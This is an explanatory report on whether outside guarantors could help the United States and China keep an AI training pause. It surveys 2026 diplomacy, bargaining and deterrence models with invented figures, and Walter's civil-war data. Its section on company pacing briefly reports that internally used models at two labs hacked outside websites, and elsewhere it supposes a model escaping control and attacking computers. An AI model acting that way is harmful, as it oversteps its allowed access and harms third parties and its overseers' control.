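# Third-party guarantors for AI restraint agreements between rival powers

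## What an outside guarantor is, and where US-China AI restraint stands

A third-party guarantor is an outside state or institution that promises to do something specific to hold the parties to an agreement. The idea comes from efforts to end wars, where an outside power may promise to station troops between two armies that have stopped fighting, or to cut off aid to whichever side starts again. An AI restraint agreement is a deal in which states pause, cap or slow some AI development or some military use of AI. It faces a similar problem, because two rivals might each accept a pause if they were sure the other would keep to it, but neither is sure. The question is whether an outsider could provide that assurance.

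The rivals that matter most are the United States and China. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues for restraint on the grounds that AI models may soon outstrip people's ability to understand and control them, and that the work of keeping control is limited by time rather than by chips, energy or money. The case against restraint rests largely on what the other country would do. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and Washington's lead official for AI talks with China, said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

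The Center for American Progress allows for two readings of that remark, and whether a guarantor would help depends on which is right. If Bessent was giving his real reason, solid evidence of a Chinese pause would remove the objection, and a guarantor who could help provide that evidence would be useful. If Washington would rather race whatever China does, a guarantor cannot make it want a deal. Guarantors address the commitment problem, in which both sides already want a deal but at least one will later have reason to break it.

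### The example agreement

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Its size is measured in operations, which are individual additions and multiplications, and the largest runs occupy big data centres for months. People who draft limits on AI are drawn to compute because chips and buildings are physical things, while a new algorithm fits on a memory stick. It is less clear how much an outsider can learn about what the chips are doing.

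It helps to have one concrete deal in view. The following agreement does not exist, and all its numbers are invented for illustration.

- The parties are a leading power and a trailing power. The leader's best models are six months ahead.
- For twelve months neither party may carry out a training run of more than 10²⁷ operations.
- Smaller training runs remain legal, and so does running any model that already exists.
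- When the twelve months end, both parties may train what they like.

Suppose that one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second (also an invented figure). A run at the limit would then take 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 11.6 million chip-days. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would finish in 116 days, while one with 10,000 would need more than three years. A cheat would therefore need a very large data centre, but with one could complete a forbidden run with about eight months of the pause left.

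Defection means breaking the agreement, secretly or openly, to gain an advantage. The hidden run just described is secret defection. A party could also defect openly by announcing in month five that it was leaving and starting to train the next morning. The main difficulty with secret defection is detecting it. Open defection needs no detection, so deterring it depends entirely on what happens to the party that leaves.

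### Who promises what

When designing an agreement, it is better to sort outsiders by what they have promised, because people use "guarantor" loosely for any outsider who takes part.

A guarantor promises that a breach of the agreement will have consequences. A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement and may owe them nothing once they have signed. An inspector promises to investigate and report its findings accurately. An arbitrator promises to rule on whether the facts amount to a breach when the parties dispute it.

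Suppose that in month four of the example agreement, an inspector reports that a data centre in the trailing power has run 150,000 chips at full load for ninety days, enough for a training run above the limit. The trailing power replies that the chips were answering users' questions, which the agreement allows. The arbitrator hears both sides and decides that the chips were used for training. The guarantor must now do what it promised, such as impose a trade penalty or hand over assets that the trailing power had deposited. The mediator's work may have ended months earlier. One institution can hold several of these roles, and whether it should is a design choice, but an institution that only mediates, inspects and arbitrates is not a guarantor.

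A guarantee should be specific enough to write in the form "if this happens, we will do that, by this date". A pledge to "support" or "witness" the agreement is too vague to fit that form.

### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by early December 2026

In early December 2026, the United States and China had no agreement like the example in force. The two governments had a dialogue, a plan for a channel to report AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions. All three came out of meetings that year between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

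US and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Washington sent technical experts but Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials, and that the discussion drifted towards trade. Later that year, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026 on the coming talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

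MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the nuclear statement but not adherence to it, because each meant to keep humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons whatever the other did. Such a promise has little need of a guarantor. A training pause has greater need of one, because each side would stop only if the other did.

The current round began in Beijing in May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described these as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. China presented the dialogue as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had issued no parallel statement when Asia Society wrote.

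At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reported that the two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House and the Chinese State Council. Their wording is nearly identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, where the State Council uses "AI". The quoted passages do not define "incident".

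ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that Trump and Xi finished without a formal AI agreement.

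An incident channel is useful if a model escapes its developer's control and begins attacking computers in the other country. It does much less to support a pause. Either government can use it to report that something has gone wrong or to complain about a suspicious data centre, but the channel gives neither the right to inspect. In the example agreement, the trailing power could use the channel to deny the ninety-day run, and the leading power would learn nothing from the denial.

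When Bessent set out American aims for the next stage on November 10, he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same story reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

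Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. An arbitrator would need to know which version the presidents had agreed to, and what "involved" requires of the human. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

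In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead and that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He may well be right about the understanding, and that may also be why it was possible. A limit on training would directly affect competition. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

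Asia Society doubts that stronger political will would be enough, because of what it calls an expertise-authority gap. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body within the Commerce Department, has the most expertise in testing advanced models, but its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary and it cannot block a release. The security agencies have more authority but are not built for that kind of testing. China has a similar problem. Many ministries share responsibility for AI, and no body is clearly empowered to judge the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce a loose set of expert channels and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

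This finding is awkward for a guarantor, because an inspector's report has to reach someone who can both understand it and order a company to stop. It is not obvious that either government has such a person.

### What the companies have said about pacing

Private companies carry out most of the largest American training runs, and several of their leaders now say publicly that development should slow down. The usual word for this is "pacing", which can mean anything from a short delay to an agreed ceiling.

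In a 2026 open letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to back international efforts to pace the development of automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which contained no explanation of how pacing would work. In July both companies disclosed that models they were using internally had hacked outside websites. They paused training, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic later called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", but the Center for American Progress points out that neither company had begun a formal pause by then.

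ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. It also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scaled back his company's development. Altman wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

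If a company slows down alone, competitors may use the time to overtake it, a risk Amodei described. OpenAI's chief scientist had already said that the best way forward includes "coordinating to slow down future development as needed", in a passage that the Center for American Progress quotes.

A coordinated slowdown would spare each company that risk, provided the others kept to it. Companies as well as states would therefore need assurance that their rivals were complying. American laboratories could perhaps monitor one another, with courts and regulators as a backstop, but laboratories in each country are beyond the reach of the other's courts.

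### Where an outsider might fit

Published advice to the two governments is divided over whether they should strike a bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander want them to exchange technical practices without trading concessions. They cite with approval Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who proposes "parallel" action, in which each country adopts the safeguards it thinks sensible and tells the other about them. Red lines and limits on release might follow once there is a minimum of trust. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and America's modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander's approach involves no exchange of promises, so there is hardly anything to guarantee, while McGuire's would need some form of assurance from the start.

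The Center for American Progress takes a position between them. It proposed five results for the September talks, including an emergency line, a joint definition of a "genuine security threat" and a working group on pacing, and argued that the two sides need a shared sense of danger more than trust. That seems right for starting a conversation but less convincing for a twelve-month pause, because a government can fear uncontrolled AI and still believe it would be safer if it developed advanced AI first.

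Outsiders have small roles in all of this. The Center for American Progress proposes that other countries, companies and civil society keep the dialogue going if Washington or Beijing refuses to engage, which is closer to mediation than to a guarantee. It also discusses a post by China Central Television, the state broadcaster, that many observers took as a signal of Beijing's terms for the talks. In the post, the broadcaster asked whether Washington should not first open its own AI companies to third-party audits. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. Such auditors would inspect companies but would have no promise between states to enforce.

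The case for or against a guarantor, whether a large state or a group of middle powers, has to rest mostly on inference from other fields. Ceasefires offer the most evidence, because outsiders have guaranteed many of them and scholars have studied what followed. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a great power guaranteeing a truce between two small armies can usually hurt either of them badly, whereas very few outsiders could do the same to the United States or China.

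## Finding out why each side expects the other to cheat

A government may expect its rival to cheat on an AI restraint agreement because it doesn't know what the rival is doing inside its data centres, because it doubts that the rival's leaders will want the same things in a year, or because it expects the rival to grow so strong that keeping the deal would no longer be worthwhile, whoever was in charge. A guarantor can do a lot about the lack of information, something about the penalty for breaking the agreement, and almost nothing about how much a government would gain by breaking it. Whoever designs a guarantee therefore needs to know which worry is blocking the deal.

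Each government's distrust can be partly explained by asking whether it would sign the twelve-month pause if its inspectors could see into every large data centre in the rival's territory every day. If it would, it lacks information, and inspection is the remedy. If it would still refuse, the next question is what it expects to go wrong. Its concern is the rival's intentions if it mentions a change of president or a faction in the army, and the rival's power if it describes what the rival could do once the pause ends. Governments may shade their answers to get better terms, so their behaviour has to count as evidence too.

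### Why rivals miss deals that would suit them both

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight instead of settling. Because war destroys wealth and lives on both sides, some settlement should leave each side better off than it can expect to be after fighting. The usual explanation for war is that no world government exists to prevent it, but Fearon objects that this explains why states are free to fight, not why they would choose to fight when a settlement would be better for both. An AI race presents the same puzzle if racing leaves both sides poorer and less safe than a pause would.

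He finds two answers convincing. One is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. Leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and resolve, and they can gain by exaggerating both, so talking does not resolve the rivals' uncertainty. In the example agreement, a trailing power would report that its chips were idle even if it were using them for a hidden training run.

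The other is the commitment problem. Fearon uses it to reinterpret preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance of power shifts. Decline alone does not explain the attack, since the rising state has every reason to prevent it by offering concessions now and later. But the declining state knows that once its rival is strong, the rival will have reason to stop making them. The political scientist Barbara Walter has made a similar argument about civil wars, in which rebels who disarm cannot easily rearm if the government breaks the peace.

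Better information does not help solve a commitment problem and can make war come sooner. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives the example of Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were at first unsure what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became more certain of his aims and concluded that they could not accept them. Similarly, an inspector might accurately report that a rival is preparing to leave the pause, and the report would end the agreement.

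### How a shift in power can defeat every bargain

In Powell's model, two states divide a stream of benefits worth one unit in each period. Either can use force at any time to lock in an expected share of the stream, but doing so destroys some of the stream. Suppose state 1 is weak now but will be stronger next period. To stop state 2 from attacking while it has the advantage, state 1 must offer at least as much as state 2 could lock in by force. State 1 can hand over everything in the current period, but it cannot credibly promise much for later because by then it will be able to take a larger share for itself.

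The model has these quantities:

- B is the present value of the whole stream.
- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what states 1 and 2 could each lock in by force at time t.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states put on the next period compared with this one.

The most that state 1 can credibly offer is 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)], which is all of today's benefits plus whatever it could not seize for itself tomorrow. If this is less than M₂(t), state 2 attacks. Since B equals 1 + δB, the inequality rearranges to Powell's condition:

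δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how far power shifts from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states can share beyond what each could secure alone. When the shift is larger than the surplus, no credible offer is big enough, even if both states know everything about each other.

As an invented example, let δ be 0.9, so B is 10. State 1 could lock in 3 today and state 2 could lock in 5, which leaves a surplus of 2. If state 1 will be able to lock in 5 tomorrow, the shift is 0.9 × 5 − 3 = 1.5, and a bargain is possible. If it will be able to lock in 6, the shift is 2.4. State 1 can then offer at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so state 2 would rather take its 5 by force.

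For war between patient states, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in one side's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the benefits that fighting destroys. If war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, no bargain can hold when that chance rises by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy more, bargains can survive a larger rise.

The logic also applies outside war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, derived the general result and found the same mechanism in models of coups and of officials shielding a policy from their successors. Leaving a pause to race is also a costly way of locking in a share, so it seems reasonable to apply the condition to it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems are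 the larger source of risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

Two variants of Powell's argument apply to the end of a pause. In the first, whoever strikes first gains an advantage, so a state that keeps negotiating shifts power to its rival. If the advantage is large enough, no bargain will hold. Two governments would be in this position near the end of a twelve-month pause if each expected to gain by restarting training a week early.

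The second variant concerns concessions that are themselves sources of power, such as a strategic hill or, plausibly, a lead in AI. Powell reports Fearon's 1996 result that the states never fight if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. A sudden jump in the balance can bring the fighting back, though in Powell's version the jump has to be fairly large. This is an argument for resuming training in small steps when a pause ends. But the peace in Fearon's result is uncomfortable for one side, which keeps giving ground because no single concession is worth a war.

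### When keeping the deal pays

Powell's condition shows whether a bargain can exist. A guarantor also needs to know whether a party that has signed will find cheating worthwhile. Let c be what the party gets by complying, g what it gets by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance that it is caught within the breakout time, which is how long a cheat needs to turn a violation into an irreversible advantage.

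A cheat gets g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. Complying pays at least as well when

c ≥ (1 − p)g − pL

Collecting the terms in p gives p(g + L) ≥ g − c, and therefore

p ≥ (g − c)/(g + L)

If g = 100, c = 10 and L = 50, in invented units, the party complies when p is at least 90/150, or 0.60. At p = 0.60, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = 10, the same as complying.

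Suppose AI turns out to matter more than the negotiators thought, and g rises to 1,000. The required chance of detection rises to 990/1,050, or 0.94. If the inspectors still catch only 60% of cheats, cheating is worth 370 on average, while complying is still worth 10. The table also shows two ways a guarantor might respond.

| Gain from cheating (g) | Value of complying (c) | Loss if caught (L) | Required chance of detection (p) |
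| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 650 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 0.86 |

Better inspection raises p, and heavier penalties raise L. The guarantor has to make the penalty thirteen times as large to bring the required p back to 0.60. Rewarding compliance instead lowers the required p only to 0.86, even with a tenfold increase in c. The guarantor cannot lower g, which depends on what AI can do and on how much the agreement leaves a cheat to gain. The parties have some control over the agreement's terms, but nobody has much control over the technology.

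The formula leaves out two complications. Deterrence depends on the potential cheat's own estimate of p, so an inspector with excellent secret methods may deter nobody. Inspectors also make mistakes. If an honest party has a chance f of being penalized, complying is worth only c − f(c + L), and the required p rises to (g − c + f(c + L))/(g + L). With the first set of numbers, a 10% rate of false accusation raises it from 0.60 to 0.64. Heavier penalties do more harm to a party punished by mistake, which is a reason not to rely on L alone.

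Rivals can also punish each other without outside help, by ending their cooperation for good. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) gives an exact condition for when that threat is enough to deter cheating in a game without a fixed end: (1 − δ)G ≤ δψv. Here δ is the value each side places on the next period relative to the present one, G is the extra gain from cheating while the other side complies, ψ is the chance that cheating sets off an alarm, and v is how much better mutual restraint is than mutual racing. If mutual racing is worth 0, the first set of numbers above gives G = 90 and v = 10. With ψ at 0.6, each side must value the next period at no less than about 94% of the present one. If g is 1,000, that minimum rises above 99%.

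That is a lot of patience to expect. Near the end of a twelve-month pause, little cooperation is left, so the threat to withdraw it also weakens just when a party is preparing to leave. Outside penalties, which Dasdan's condition does not include, can still apply then.

### When each side would hold back if the other did

In the cases discussed so far, each side is tempted to cheat even if its rival is honest. In the best-known model of this kind, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. But a government might dislike racing and do it only because it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this situation a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a stag hunt.

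Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a side gets 10 if both sides hold back, −40 if it alone holds back, 5 if it alone races and 0 if both race. Let q be its confidence that the rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 10q − 40(1 − q), or 50q − 40, and racing is worth 5q. Holding back is the better choice when 45q ≥ 40, so the side must be at least 89% sure that its rival will hold back too.

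Neither side wants to cheat an honest partner here, because restraint is worth 10 to it and cheating only 5. With g = 5 and c = 10, the compliance condition gives a negative threshold, so a party certain that its rival will comply would comply too, even without inspection. But if each party were only 85% sure that the other would comply, both would race.

Reassurance does more than punishment in this case. Suppose a government is 70% sure that its rival is holding back, and an inspector who would catch a hidden run 80% of the time, and who never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The government's confidence should rise to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.30 × 0.20), or 92%, which is high enough for it to restrain itself. If the inspector would catch only 60% of hidden runs, its confidence would rise to only 85%, which is slightly too low. The threat of a penalty still helps, because it gives each side another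 reason to believe that the other will comply. But a vague public suspicion could break an agreement that neither side wanted to break.

### Whether AI is a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma. Those who favour racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat great powers could also destroy its own builders if they lost control of it, and whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. A state that understood these dangers would not want to race against a rival that was holding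 back.

They conclude that verification can be far from perfect and that an agreement would need little enforcement. Fear of the conflict that a race would bring might be enough to enforce it. They see a lack of political will as the larger obstacle.

Their illustrative payoffs favor restraint much more than the ones above. Both sides get 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a side that races alone gets 2 and a side that restrains itself alone gets 0. (Their table has to be read with the row player's payoff second, because in the usual order restraint would be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.) With these payoffs, a side does better by restraining itself if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

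The difference between 11% and 89% comes mostly from how bad it is to be left behind. If a is the loss from restraining oneself alone rather than joining the race, and b is the loss from racing alone rather than sharing in restraint, the confidence threshold is a/(a + b). Katzke and Futerman write that the threshold falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true if the gap widens because racing becomes more dangerous to the racer. For example, if the invented payoffs are changed to −35 for mutual racing and −20 for racing alone, the threshold drops from 89% to 14%. But if being left behind gets worse and nothing else changes, the threshold rises.

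In another example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. The paper treats loss of control and Chinese dominance as equally bad, and concludes that a state concerned with its own survival would build. By that reasoning, the United States would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too. So AI could well be a trust dilemma and still need very good verification.

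Dasdan argues instead that racing is plausibly the better choice whatever others do. If competitors hold back, whoever accelerates may take a whole market or a decisive strategic lead, and if competitors accelerate, whoever holds back may never recover. He also notes that a formal model by Abraham and colleagues gives a prisoner's dilemma for some parameter values and an assurance game for others.

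In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. "Restraint" here means not exploiting an advantage, whereas in a pause it means not building one. They describe two obstacles that may make a promise of restraint fail even if the government making it is sincere.

The power shift problem is that a signal has to remain convincing after the United States has become far stronger. A penalty that looks huge today may look trivial to a country that AI has made much richer, and other states may no longer be able to impose it. This weakens public promises most. In the paper's model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what that government would gain from domination. Spending money up front to show good faith does not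 help, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a peaceful one to spend money to gain time. The paper finds more promise in assets that a state forfeits if it breaks its word, as in escrow, but concludes that probably no politically acceptable amount would be large enough.

The type shift problem is that a government's intentions change. New leaders take office, and current ones may want more as they become able to get it. Suppose the rival would lose k by fighting a preventive war and V by being dominated. It will refrain from war only if it thinks the chance that the other side will turn aggressive is at most k/V. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it will tolerate a 10% chance, but if it would lose 1,000 from domination, it will tolerate only 1%. A guarantor that can inspect chips and buildings still cannot inspect the intentions of a future government.

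Patell and Guest think that real conditions may be easier than this. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it. If the rival puts these chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, each assuming the ones before it, the overall danger is 6%, below the 10% limit. These percentages are invented, but they show how modest reassurances can be enough when a rival is uncertain.

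Fearon himself doubts that the shift would be so large. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AI is unlikely to remove the danger of nuclear retaliation. Bombs can be delivered without missiles, for example, and nobody could test a perfect first strike in advance. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear forces make invading it very unattractive. If he is right, the military part of g is much smaller than many people fear. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that a government convinced its deterrent is about to fail may attack even if that belief is false.

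*The Manhattan Trap* and *Demonstrating Restraint* conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. Katzke and Futerman ask whether states would agree not to build superintelligence, while Patell and Guest ask what happens if one state builds it. A permanent ban that held would keep the second question from arising, but a twelve-month pause would only postpone it.

American officials' statements fit both readings. Bessent's remark about China is what a government in a trust dilemma would say, while Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that racing has its own attractions. A designer who is unsure should probably plan for the temptation to cheat. Inspection is useful in either case, and including unnecessary penalties does less harm than omitting necessary ones, provided that false alarms are rare.

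### Why the leader and the trailing power fear different things

In the example agreement, the leader fears losing its lead. Inspection directly addresses the risk that the trailing power will catch up through a hidden training run. But the trailing power may also catch up without breaking the agreement, by improving its algorithms and training smaller models. Inspectors couldn't report that as a breach and a guarantor couldn't punish it, so the leader has to accept it or negotiate different terms.

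The leader may also expect to win the race and prefer winning to any pause. Dasdan replies that a badly controlled system would endanger the winner along with everyone else. A leader that does not believe this would refuse a pause even if a guarantor could ensure that its rival complied.

The trailing power has less to fear from the pause itself than from what the leader does afterward. A secret training run by the leader would widen the gap, but even if both sides comply fully, the leader may still be well ahead when the pause ends. Patell and Guest note that a small lead in AI could compound into a much larger one. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Inspections during the pause can't show how the leader will behave after it ends, so the trailing power would need promises that outlast the pause, with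 consequences for breaking them. Those promises might not have to be permanent, since Patell and Guest observe that reassurance has to hold only until the strategic situation changes.

Each side can therefore see itself as the declining state in Powell's model. The leader may fear that its rival will catch up during the pause, while the trailing power may fear that the leader will pull further ahead once it ends. Extending the pause from twelve months to twenty-four would ease the trailing power's fear but worsen the leader's.

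## Checking how outside guarantees have performed in ceasefires

Quantitative studies mostly find that peace agreements hold better when outside powers promise to uphold them. The evidence is strongest for agreements in civil wars. It is weaker for agreements in wars between states, which resemble an AI pause more closely, and very thin for agreements between great powers.

### Civil wars with and without a guarantor

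The best-known result comes from Barbara Walter's *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), which examined 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The criteria for inclusion included at least a thousand battle deaths a year and effective resistance from both sides. Only about 20% of civil wars in that period ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55% of wars between states.

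The two sides held serious talks in 17 of the 41 wars. Walter left out meetings where delegates only stalled, and talks held after one side had effectively lost. A settlement counted as a success if both sides had bargained over it, both survived as organised groups, and the war did not resume for at least five years. A guarantee was any outside promise, explicit or implied, to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty.

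| Civil wars ending 1940–1990 | Lasting settlement | Victory for one side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Talks, with an outside guarantee | 6 | 0 |
| Talks, no outside guarantee | 2 | 9 |
| No serious talks | 0 | 24 |

The six guaranteed settlements were in Lebanon (1958 and 1976), the Dominican Republic, Sudan, Zimbabwe and Nicaragua, and all six succeeded. If the guarantees had been assigned at random among the 17 negotiations, the chance of all six going to successful ones would have been about 1 in 440.

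Other explanations accounted for success much less well than guarantees did. Across the 17 negotiations, success had a correlation of 0.78 with a guarantee and −0.06 with the presence of a mediator, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Finding terms was not the main difficulty either, since 94% of the negotiations produced at least a draft ceasefire.

Among all 41 wars Walter studied, long and deadly ones were more likely to reach a settlement, but among the 17 with talks, neither length nor the death rate made any difference. Suffering seems to have pushed the sides to negotiate without helping them agree. An AI accident might likewise frighten Washington and Beijing into negotiating but leave them as unable as before to trust a pause. A military stalemate did help talks succeed (0.49), perhaps because evenly matched sides have less to fear from a surprise attack.

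### Why disarming makes the difference

When two states make peace, both armies go home and stay armed. A surprise attack may restart the war, but the victim can still fight, and may even have used the truce to restock. A country emerging from civil war has to end up with one army, so the rebels, the government or both must disband the forces that protect them. After that, neither side can punish the other for cheating. Walter argues that both sides expect this and refuse to sign.

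Disarming slowly does not solve the problem, because each side can foresee that it will eventually be unable to defend itself and that its enemy need only wait until then. Even a 5% chance of being massacred may make a plan look unacceptable.

The guerrillas fighting white-minority rule in Zimbabwe signed the 1979 peace agreement only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government took office. The agreement required the guerrillas to gather at known assembly points, where they would be easy to attack. Robert Mugabe, one of their leaders, had said in 1977 that he would rather his side control the army and his opponents hold every seat in parliament than the reverse. He later called the Commonwealth troops' presence at the assembly points "the really vital element".

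The two settlements that lasted without a guarantor, in Colombia and Yemen, fit the explanation. Neither country had rival standing armies to disband, so neither side had to go through a period when it couldn't defend itself. In Colombia, small bands of armed peasants had done much of the fighting, and in Yemen the royalists had to hire tribal forces for each large operation.

The compliance condition shows roughly how much the difference matters. In the same invented example, g = 100, c = 10, and a rival that is still armed can impose a loss of 50 on a cheat. The required chance of detection is then 0.60, and a guarantor who adds another 50 to the loss lowers it to 0.45. If the rival has disarmed and can impose no loss, the required chance is 0.90, and the same guarantor lowers it to 0.60. The guarantee therefore reduces the required chance by twice as much when the parties can no longer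 defend themselves.

One of Walter's results does not fit the theory well. If disarmament were the only obstacle, wars of secession should be easier to settle, because the two sides could divide the country and each keep an army. But only one of seven such wars ended in a settlement, in Sudan, where the rebels accepted regional self-government. Letting both sides keep their weapons was not enough to produce a deal, and Walter suggests this is because governments fear looking unable to hold their territory.

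The terms of a settlement also affected how much the outside guarantor had to commit. In Sudan, Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia gave the southern rebels little more than his personal word that they would be safe. But the agreement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's settlements contained few such protections. The United States backed the 1958 settlement with about 14,000 troops, and Syria sent some 30,000 in 1976. Six cases cannot establish a rule, but it makes sense that a guarantor has less to do when the parties can protect themselves.

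### How much six out of six is worth

A perfect record in a small sample depends heavily on how the researcher sorted the cases. Chad's 1979 accord relied on a neutral force from Guinea, Benin and Congo, which did not arrive on time. Uganda's 1985 accord called for a force from Kenya, Tanzania, Britain and Canada, but Britain and Canada declined to take part. Both accords collapsed, and Walter counts both as having had no guarantee.

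That is reasonable for testing whether real protection helps, but less useful to a government deciding whether to sign. The government knows what outsiders have promised or what the treaty expects of them, but not whether they will turn up. If Chad and Uganda count as guaranteed, six of the eight guaranteed cases succeeded, compared with two of the other nine.

Counting Lebanon in 1976 as a success is also generous, since historians usually date that civil war from 1975 to 1990. If Lebanon is counted as a failure, guarantees still have the better record, with five successes in eight cases compared with two in nine without them. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine.

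The five-year test is fairly short as well. Sudan's settlement passed it but broke down in 1983, after eleven years. Relapse is common. *Why Peace Endures* (Caplan 2017) reports that 59 of the 105 countries that had a civil war between 1945 and 2013 later fell back into violent conflict. This matters more for a permanent limit on AI than for a twelve-month pause.

Vietnam and Laos may be the more relevant failures for a pause with a fixed end. Outside forces withdrew from both countries after the 1973 agreements, and fighting soon resumed. Walter argues that the presence of these forces did not help keep the peace because everyone knew they meant to leave by a certain date, which was often announced. A guarantee that expires on the same day as the pause would have a similar weakness, particularly for the trailing power, whose main fear is what the leading power will do after the pause ends.

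These cases also don't clearly show whether the successes came from the outsider's force or its monitoring. The 1997 article says that unarmed observers achieve little unless someone has promised to use force. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, makes a looser claim, crediting third parties that stepped in to "enforce or verify" the transition. In most of the successes the same outsider did both, so the record does not show how well an outsider that only inspected would have done.

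### Ceasefires between states

Wars between states offer a closer comparison, because both sides usually keep their forces. Virginia Page Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, used hazard analysis to study how long peace lasted after such wars. The method estimates the risk that fighting will resume at each moment, given that it hasn't resumed yet, and how that risk varies with features of the ceasefire. It can include cases where peace is still holding when the data end, without needing to know how long that peace will last.

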